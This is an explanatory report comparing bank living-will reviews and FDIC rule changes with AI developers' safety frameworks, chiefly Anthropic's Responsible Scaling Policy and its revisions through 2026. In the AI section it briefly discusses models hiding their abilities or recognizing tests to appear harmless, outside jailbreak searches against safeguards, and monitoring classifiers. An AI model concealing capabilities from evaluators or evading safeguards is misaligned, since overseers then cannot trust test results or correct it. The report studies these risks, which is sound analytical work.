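The agencies found a weakness in four of the eight plans, those of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). Each weakness concerned how the bank would unwind its derivatives.

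### The fast run and the slow run

Unwinding derivatives means closing the contracts or getting other firms to take them over. A bank has to estimate how long this would take and how much money it would lose, because it uses those figures in the capital and cash estimates on which its bankruptcy trigger is based.

The banks had made these estimates for the scenario in their own plans, but the agencies asked for new estimates using a different scenario. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's (2024) letter to Citigroup, the bank first had to produce results in a short time (the fast run), then repeat the exercise with more time to check the figures through its normal procedures (the slow run). The agencies wanted to know whether the bank could quickly produce accurate figures for a crisis it hadn't planned for.

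Citigroup could not put updated scenarios and assumptions into its forecasts, and unreliable data contributed to "materially inaccurate" estimates of the capital and cash it would need. Its controls to compensate for the bad data were also weak.

An error like this could make a plan fail even if everyone followed it. The invented group in the 2016 example needs $70 billion for its subsidiaries and files for bankruptcy when it has $76 billion left. If unwinding its derivatives would actually cost another $10 billion, its directors could file on the day the plan requires and still be $4 billion short.

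In their letter to Goldman, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) found that the bank didn't divide its portfolio finely enough to measure how long complex trades would take to exit or what that would cost. They told it to stop assuming that other firms would take over all its positions at the end of the resolution period. Goldman had offered a long list of possible buyers for its businesses in 2012, and eleven years later it still assumed that buyers would be available.

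JPMorgan couldn't update some of the economic conditions in its calculations, and Bank of America's strategy wouldn't work for some derivatives, Bloomberg (2024) reported.

Citigroup's and JPMorgan's problems could have stayed hidden for years in written plans, because a forecast for one fixed scenario doesn't show whether the bank can produce a forecast for a different one. An AI company's problems could stay hidden in the same way if it rehearsed an emergency only in the form its own safety framework described.

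The banks did pass some tests. Citigroup and Goldman both showed that they could still manage their collateral after the agencies changed the conditions.

Even with drills, it was still necessary to read the documents. Goldman had a secured support agreement with its subsidiaries, in place since 2017, but had let a related public filing lapse. Without a current filing, a claim on collateral may not hold up against other creditors. The agencies warned that the lapse could have undermined the part of Goldman's strategy that relied on the agreement. A drill on cash forecasts would probably never have revealed the problem.

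### Another split over Citigroup

The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency and found its plan not credible, but the Federal Reserve considered the weakness only a shortcoming. Because the agencies disagreed, it counted as a shortcoming, so Citigroup did not have to resubmit its plan, Reuters (2024) reported. Citigroup still had to send the agencies a repair timetable by September 1, 2024, and show in its July 2025 plan that it had finished the repairs.

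The agencies had also disagreed in 2014 and 2016, when they were mostly judging written plans. In 2024 they described a failed test in the same words in a joint letter, but still disagreed about how serious the failure was. The test had shown what was wrong with Citigroup's forecasts, but deciding how wrong a forecast can be before the plan stops being credible will always require judgement.

The milder finding looked generous given Citigroup's record. The bank still hadn't fixed the data problems the agencies had found in its 2021 plan. The agencies connected the new weakness to those problems and said they had "significant concerns" about how long the repairs would take.

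### No shortcomings in May 2026

The next review was the first in which none of the eight banks had a shortcoming or a deficiency. On May 22, 2026, the agencies also cleared the plans of 56 foreign banks, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026), and announced that the four banks with derivatives weaknesses had dealt with them.

The agencies, quoted in Banking Dive, said Citigroup had built a new forecasting system and could now model several scenarios, and JPMorgan could now change the economic and market inputs and update its estimates rapidly. The banks had lacked these abilities in 2024, so the improvement seems real.

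The evidence that the weakness was fixed is weaker than the evidence that it existed. The agencies had discovered it by giving the banks an unfamiliar scenario. In their letter to Goldman, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) said they based their conclusion that it was fixed on a review of the new plan and reports from the bank's own risk managers and internal auditors. They did not mention a second fast run. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that the agencies cited such internal checks for all four banks, and links the change to a deregulatory administration and a shortage of supervisory staff.

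Repeating the 2024 test with new numbers would have been more convincing than reports from internal auditors, whose employer wants the shortcoming closed. Those reports are still useful, because internal auditors know the systems better than a visiting regulator does.

The agencies ran a good new exercise that began to fill a gap in the 2016 guidance, which hadn't required banks to plan for the very largest losses. In 2024 the agencies told the banks to explain how they would keep critical operations going if they entered bankruptcy with far less money than they needed. During the 2025 review they gave Goldman a scenario with this kind of shortfall and asked it to find the money, move it to the right subsidiaries and explain the situation to its directors.

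Goldman passed the exercise. Its options included selling assets faster, delaying less important payments and borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks. These are sensible, but an exercise can't show what price the assets would fetch in a panic. Borrowing from the Federal Reserve also takes preparation, as Silicon Valley Bank learned in 2023.

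### Gould's objections

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, abstained from the board's vote on the May letters. In a statement published by the OCC, which he heads, he called the letters "relatively benign" but said the process behind them was seriously flawed and, in his opinion, "extralegal".

Gould's main complaint is that the agencies create binding requirements in letters and guidance without first asking for public comment. The capital and liquidity estimates began this way, as did the 2024 demand for an "assurance framework", a system through which a bank identifies, tests and reports on its own ability to carry out its plan. He said banks had gone from planning to "planning plus capabilities" and then to assurance of those capabilities, with no sign of where this would end.

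This objection has some merit. Banks spent years guessing what "credible" meant, and when a requirement first appears in a letter, nobody can argue against it beforehand. But the agencies could fix that by proposing the requirements publicly rather than abandoning them.

Gould's other argument is less persuasive. He thinks regulators should stop trying to eliminate the risk that a giant bank's failure won't go according to plan, because "it will almost certainly not". That is a good reason to distrust a detailed plan, but it is also the best reason to test whether a bank can cope when its plan is wrong, as the agencies did with the unfamiliar scenario and the shortfall.

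### American Express and "significant uncertainty"

On September 29, 2026, the agencies published letters on the October 2025 plans of 15 more banking organizations (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). They found no formal deficiencies but cited "significant uncertainty" about whether American Express's plan was feasible (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026).

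They didn't call it a shortcoming either, which is odd, because doubt about feasibility is what makes a weakness a shortcoming.

Gould voted against this letter. According to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026), he objected that the agencies had told American Express to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it didn't. The agencies could still act more severely after the next plan. He said the changes most likely to protect American Express from such action would be costly and inappropriate for a bank that isn't systemically important. He also said banks should organize themselves to serve customers rather than to fail.

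If Gould has described the letter fairly, American Express is in much the same position as the eleven banks that received letters in 2014. It knows that regulators are unhappy but not what would satisfy them. A formal shortcoming might have helped the bank more, because the agencies would then have had to specify the weakness and tell the bank to fix it.

### The FDIC rewrites the insured-bank plan

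The FDIC has gone much further with the insured-bank plan, which it controls alone. It first responded to the bank failures of 2023 by asking banks for more in *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024). The rule, published that July, required full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. The larger banks had to imagine a realistic failure and set out a strategy for it, normally using a bridge bank. The FDIC could also make any covered bank demonstrate the capabilities it described.

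Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, voted against the rule because he thought it went "far beyond" the lessons of 2023, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). He had said in April 2023, a month after Silicon Valley Bank failed, that the FDIC and potential buyers would decide how to resolve a regional bank at the time of its failure, whatever the bank had written beforehand.

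In April 2025 the FDIC, by then run by Hill, waived parts of the rule that called for "speculative analysis" or information of relatively low value, as quoted in the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). Banks no longer had to supply a failure scenario, use a bridge bank strategy or estimate what the whole bank would sell for. The FDIC also said it would look mainly at the quality and thoroughness of the filings and would not comprehensively verify what banks could do.

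On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed making the change permanent and extending it. The table draws on Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) and on Seay (2026).

| | 2024 rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | 48 banks with at least $50 billion in assets | 32 banks with at least $100 billion, a threshold that would rise with inflation |
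| Filing cycle | Every two years for banks in the eight largest groups and every three for others, with updates in between | Every three years, with notices of major changes only |
| Strategy and failure scenario | Required from banks with at least $100 billion, before the 2025 waivers | Dropped |
| Operational tests | The FDIC may require them | The FDIC may not require them |
| FDIC's verdict | Whether the plan is credible | Whether the filing meets the requirements in all material respects |
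| Public section and board approval | Required | Dropped |

The proposal would remove more than half of the required content, and the FDIC expects the paperwork for each filing to fall by about half. The filings would no longer contain a plan, and their name would change from "resolution plan" to "resolution submission".

Some of the new requirements come directly from experience. Banks would have to map their computer systems and list the times of day at which they finish processing deposits and loans. When the FDIC closes a bank on a Friday, it has to know when it can stop or redirect the movement of money. That night, this information would be more useful than more written analysis of hypothetical buyers.

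### Lower fees for banks that are ready

The FDIC put its replacement for mandatory testing in a separate proposal on deposit insurance fees. The proposal would let banks earn two discounts, each worth 0.5 basis points (0.005 percent) of the base used to calculate their fees, which is roughly a bank's assets minus its equity.

To earn the first discount, a bank would have 48 hours to fill a virtual data room (a secure website for potential buyers) with everything they would need to prepare a bid. The FDIC would repeat the test every three years and give no partial credit. To earn the other discount, a bank would give the FDIC temporary access to its data, including deposit and loan records, so that the FDIC could build systems to receive that data if the bank failed suddenly.

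For a bank with a base of $200 billion, each discount would be worth $10 million a year, which could easily pay for a drill. The discounts would be open to banks the FDIC classifies as "large" or "highly complex", a class that would start at $30 billion in assets under the proposal.

The 48-hour limit suits the weekend sales that Hill favors, since a buyer who can't see the loan book has to guess or stay away. A data room is also easy to judge. Regulators have reached opposite conclusions about credibility three times, but they could hardly do so about whether the documents are there.

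The test has two weaknesses. Banks would get at least four weeks' notice, whereas the FDIC had one day's warning of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The test is also voluntary, so the banks most likely to fail it are the most likely to stay out. Losing the discount might not deter them much, since the FDIC proposed to cut every large bank's rate by one basis point, half of the maximum reduction, even if the bank did nothing.

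Sullivan & Cromwell report the FDIC's estimate that large banks would pay $3.4 billion less a year if they all earned both discounts. About half would come from the cut every bank gets, so the discounts for readiness would cost the FDIC roughly $1.7 billion a year. To pay for themselves, they would have to prevent a loss the size of Silicon Valley Bank's, about $20 billion, roughly every twelve years.

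Both measures were still proposals in late July 2026, and the FDIC took comments on them until August 31. Its board had already voted to exempt every covered bank from filing under the old requirements in 2027.

### Britain and the European Union

The Bank of England requires the largest British banks to assess their own readiness for resolution, report the results to regulators and publish a summary. It then publishes its own assessment of each bank, so outsiders can compare the two.

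In the European Union, the authorities write the plan. Cleary Gottlieb explains that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, does this for the most important banks. The banks supply data, map the services that their critical functions depend on, and must demonstrate how they could keep those services running during a resolution. The Board also expects them to rehearse steps such as a bail-in.

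Under the FDIC's proposal, the regulator would take over more of the work of devising a strategy, which Cleary Gottlieb sees as a move toward the European approach. The proposal is closer to that approach in who writes the plan, but European banks still have to demonstrate that they are ready, and the FDIC would give up its power to make American banks do so. The proposal would also end the public section of the plans, while British banks have to publish more.

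### Better methods or fading memories?

Regulators may have learned from experience, turning to drills and data after long narratives about imaginary failures proved nearly useless in March 2023. The dates partly support this reading. The agencies announced their turn to testing in 2019, well before the present officials took office, and Hill was criticizing hypothetical scenarios within weeks of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

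The less flattering explanation is that oversight loosened as the crisis receded. Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) describes the FDIC as sharply scaling back a system it had expanded after the 2023 failures. The FDIC had also suspended insured-bank plans in 2018, and was still catching up when the banks failed in 2023. Moore & Van Allen add that the OCC has withdrawn its guidelines on recovery planning, which covers how a bank in trouble would save itself.

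Both explanations are partly right, but for different parts of the record. The case for learning is strongest for the holding-company plans, where the agencies tested the largest banks on scenarios the banks hadn't chosen, found faults that mattered, and expect to run more tests in 2027. For the insured-bank plans, learning explains why the FDIC would drop the failure scenarios, but not why it would also give up its power to order tests, since a regulator that had come to value tests over written plans would be expected to keep that power.

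The FDIC may have a legal reason. Critics, including Gould, have questioned whether it ever had clear authority to demand these plans, while its authority to set insurance fees is well established. Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the proposals reflect the FDIC's wish for firmer legal footing. If so, a voluntary test that survives in court could be more useful than a mandatory one that is struck down. The legal reason wouldn't explain why the FDIC wants to end the public section or the requirement for board approval.

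The 2027 reviews should help show whether the banks deserved their clean letters in 2026. The letters will look deserved if the agencies give the four banks another unfamiliar scenario and publish accurate results. If the agencies again rely on the banks' own auditors and find nothing wrong, outsiders will be unable to tell whether the banks were well prepared or the regulators were lenient. For the data-room test, it would be useful to know how many banks volunteer, how many fail, and what the FDIC does about those that refuse.

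The FDIC's own staffing would show just as clearly whether it is really taking over the planning. Gould argues that the FDIC shouldn't outsource its job of resolving banks to the banks, which is reasonable if the FDIC then does the work. To do that, it would fully staff the branch that was so short of people in 2023, train the branch's staff on the new data and rehearse its own weekend sales. But Gould told the FDIC board in June that he would seek changes in the agency's structure and staffing to reduce "bureaucratic incentives to perpetuate or expand this exercise".

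## 2023 to 2025: AI companies adopt conditional safety commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, now called METR.

Anthropic (2023) modeled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a set of dangerous abilities with required safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level, it would pause training or delay the release. The company defined in detail only ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level up. It admitted that defining the levels as it went was "building the airplane while flying it", but promised to define ASL-4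 before training any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework marked "beta". OpenAI planned to rate each model's risks in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop one further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, listed dangerous capability levels but let the company choose the safeguards for each level case by case. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks, pointed out this gap in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

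The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) notes that the companies also promised public transparency, except for information that would increase risk or was commercially sensitive. Bank regulators, by contrast, can read the confidential section of a living will.

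The companies have since replaced all three early frameworks, and every version discussed below is out of date. According to METR, OpenAI was on its second version and Google DeepMind on version 3.0 by December 2025. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

### The case for if-then commitments

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky gave the example of an AI model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that help. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained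 model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model.

Conditional commitments appeal mainly because people can agree on them without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will see one as urgent, while someone who expects them in fifty years will think it requires little more than some testing. With such a commitment, a company's testers also know what to look for and its safety teams know what to build.

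But a company that thinks the threshold is far away gives up almost nothing by signing the promise. Its signature is therefore little evidence of what it would do if it reached the threshold early and a pause would cost it billions.

Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. He saw them as a way to try out ideas that regulators could later enforce, perhaps in as little as two years. He suggested that, in the meantime, companies could include escape clauses that would let them stop complying if a competitor without such a policy was close to building more capable models.

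Several companies did something similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real restrictions, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many companies each add a small risk to what others have already released, until the total is large.

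### Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold

This report can trace only one of these thresholds from the written promise to the company's response. In May 2025, concerns about biological weapons led Anthropic to use its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for those safeguards once a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. An unclear result would therefore lead to more protection. This is the right default because the company has a commercial reason to find its own model harmless.

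Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on testing the model, gives the results. The table shows five of the tests.

| Test | Outside experts involved | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Deloitte graded the plans | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
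| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them | Below 50% rules out the threshold; above 80% suggests the model has crossed it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio wrote them | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the limit |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Deloitte staff wrote them | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
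| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | SecureBio designed the test | A complete design that works for at least one pathogen | None |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude averaged 63 percent, but every plan contained critical failures.

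The result was below the lower limit, but it was very imprecise because there were so few participants. Anthropic gave a margin of error of 13 percentage points for each group. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both limits. No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 times the control group's score, because that group scored 25 percent and even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. Anthropic had an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the gap between the two groups' scores, no model could have reached it either.

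The other tests gave conflicting results. Claude Opus 4 crossed the upper line on one virology task and scored between the lines on the other. It beat the experts' average on the virology questions, but so had the previous model, which Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic no longer considered that test informative. Claude Opus 4 scored far below the limit on the weapons knowledge questions. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

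Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it activated the safeguards without concluding that it had. It made the opposite decision about Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic had other reasons to think it safer, including a planning-trial result of only 1.7 times the control group's score. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they rested on judgment about mixed results, and another company could have decided differently from the same numbers.

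The public evidence was also thinner for the other risks the threshold covered. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks but shared only high-level results with the company, which doesn't publish them.

### What followed, and who could have objected

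The new safeguards included separate AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The company reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that this and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it found ways to fix them. When it repeated its own biology-related prompts with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

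To protect the model weights, Anthropic required a second person to approve access to them and began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, since a thief would need to move a very large file. In its policy, Anthropic had expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. The actual share was 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" roles.

One internal team at Anthropic wrote the report on the model's abilities, and another criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision about which safeguards the model needed. The policy required them to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, before releasing a model. Employees could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and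 Anthropic promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

Deloitte and the other outside experts could have raised concerns, but the policy gave them no veto. No American regulator could reject the framework either, whereas bank regulators can reject a living will.

On May 14, 2025, shortly before it had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic published the change, and it may have been justified, since defending against skilled employees is very hard. Outsiders who thought the old standard mattered could object, but they had no way to stop it.

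Even so, the activation is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a conditional commitment, because Anthropic accepted extra cost and inconvenience before it was sure it had to. It is weaker evidence that a company would keep a commitment to pause, since the safeguards added only moderate computing costs and Anthropic could still release its model.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve published frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

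A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

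Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them measurable definitions. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI systems mostly described research still to be done. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had broken its commitments.

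Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. The percentages therefore measure how far companies are from a standard they never agreed to meet. The study also assesses what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. The comparison with the best existing practices is harder to dismiss, because for each item at least one competitor had already made a stronger commitment.

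METR's comparison looks more favorable because it counts whether a framework contains an element at all. By December 2025 all twelve frameworks contained some form of accountability, up from ten in METR's March count, and all twelve described safeguards for released models. Only seven, the same number as in March, included plans to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. This gap matters because a company that doesn't test for a model's full abilities may never notice that the model has crossed a threshold.

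The two studies are compatible because a framework can mention accountability without naming a senior executive responsible for risk. The median score for having such an executive was zero.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, though the views are their own. They reviewed five frameworks, including Anthropic's March 2025 version and OpenAI's 2023 original.

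They argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way to prompt it, or the model may hide what it can do. A test score is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and a framework that treats a low score as proof of safety is using it as a maximum. None of the five frameworks adequately allowed for dangerous models that pass the tests.

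Collman and colleagues' other main complaint is that companies plan only for the dangers they can describe. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Yet it also promised to make a compelling case that it was leaving no substantial threat untested. They reasonably object that a company's inability to assess a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

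They want companies to estimate the total probability of catastrophe, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to say what probability would make them stop. Companies have mostly avoided this because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, they have no equivalent of the records nuclear engineers use to see how often parts fail. Their estimates are therefore mostly qualitative, and any numbers usually come from asking experts.

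A made-up probability can mislead people, but so can the word "acceptable", which hides the same guess. Publishing the guess as a range would at least let outsiders argue with it and notice when it changes. But the guess could still be wrong, and a company that wanted to continue could choose a low number.

The criticism about testing applies less to Anthropic's May 2025 decision. Anthropic tested versions of the model without safeguards, gave them extra tools, and treated uncertainty as a reason for more protection. These measures still wouldn't catch a model that hid its abilities well enough to look harmless on every test.

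### Plans that companies meant to revise

The companies respond to many of these criticisms by saying they never presented the early frameworks as finished. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as "iterative", with companies adding or changing the risks they cover as they learn more. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, likewise argued for releasing early versions and improving them, because a mature science of AI risk could take too long to develop.

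This answers the complaint that the first frameworks were incomplete well, and banks also needed several rounds to produce useful plans. It is less reassuring when companies weaken their commitments, because they can describe almost any such change as learning. Stelling and colleagues found cases where companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change improves a safety commitment or weakens it. The company admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Its new policy then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Better tests half as often might well be an improvement, but Anthropic was able to extend a deadline it had missed without needing outside approval.

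Bank regulators also loosened their schedule, for similar reasons. The banks, however, couldn't do it for themselves.

### Compared with the first bank plans

In both the early AI frameworks and the living wills of 2012, firms chose convenient assumptions that nobody had tested. The two are less comparable in their triggers.

A bank can count its liquid assets every day and compare them with the level at which its parent should file for bankruptcy. That level may be miscalculated, as Citigroup's was, but the bank is still measuring the money it will need. An AI company can't directly measure whether a novice could build a weapon with its model, because the test would involve building one. It has to combine substitutes, such as written plans and virology questions, which may give conflicting results.

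Companies use different baselines. OpenAI compared the help its model gave with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used those available in 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's, even if both ran the same experiment.

Anthropic's first policy made a serious attempt to leave time to act. It used "effective compute", a rough measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic would test a model at least every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed to set the warning level six times below the danger level. If danger began at 60 units, the warning level would be 10. A model could pass a test at just under 10 units and not face another until just under 40, but Anthropic would still catch it before it reached 60.

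The arithmetic depends on knowing where 60 is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that existing techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Bank triggers have a similar weakness when money leaves faster than forecast. In 2025 Anthropic noted a further problem for AI models, which is that working out whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Anthropic had time in May 2025 because it had published plans for the safeguards seven months earlier and had decided to use them on its next top model before the tests were conclusive.

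A company may have the resources for some of its promised responses but not others. Anthropic had the staff and software for ASL-3 but had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards. Its 2023 policy had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. By March 2025, the company promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold only before training or deploying a model that reached it.

A long pause would cost far more than new filters, since a company would still have to pay its staff and computing bills while competitors took its customers. In 2023 Anthropic said it would manage its "plans and finances" to support a long pause. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had removed this pledge by March 2025, and that none of the other four frameworks they reviewed had a similar pledge. Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security fell short, and to run exercises for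 incidents that included a pause. Since 2016 the largest banks have had to work out how much money their plans need and keep it available, but Anthropic's policy set aside no money for a pause.

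## 2026: AI companies revise their commitments

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still describes the safeguards such models would need, but Anthropic now recommends them to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

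### What version 3.0 changed

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now sets out the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and those it thinks every leading developer should adopt.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to do widens as models get more dangerous. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones it has used since May 2025, and it expects this to satisfy its own recommendation. If a model could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that not even users backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. But it commits only to some security research, monitoring and reporting, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

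| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release, subject to an escape clause | Delay only in two competitive situations |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds: doing an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically speeding up progress | One threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Future safeguards | Required, but mostly undefined | Non-binding goals in a public Roadmap |
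| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
| Outside review of reports | Some expert input | Required if a model passes the automated-research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted |

In the first situation, Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that passes the automated-research threshold. It would then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, unless it lost the lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic would then delay until it could make an equally strong case. If even one of those competitors can't make such a case, the second promise doesn't apply. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether it is in either situation.

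On February 10, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower automated-research threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

A Risk Report must give Anthropic's view of the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already impose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its argument about misbehaving models could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than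 the company believes.

The Roadmap's goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic met one in April by launching some ambitious security research projects, which is a low bar because launching a project is easy. Another goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of paid searches. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but the goal was specific enough for an outsider to dispute that judgment.

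### Four more versions by July

Anthropic then amended the policy four times in just over three months. In version 3.1, it clarified the automated-research threshold and stated that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it. In version 3.2, it let the Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Previously, a model would cross it by significantly helping to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model has to help more, by substituting for one of the world's few leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

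Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July 8, required that at least 200 employees see a completely unredacted Risk Report, rather than all staff with regular clearance as before. It also required the company to disclose where it had redacted the public version. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

The same update revised the automated-research threshold again. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, at least partly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. The pace has doubled if they make two years' worth of gains, or 81-fold, in one year.

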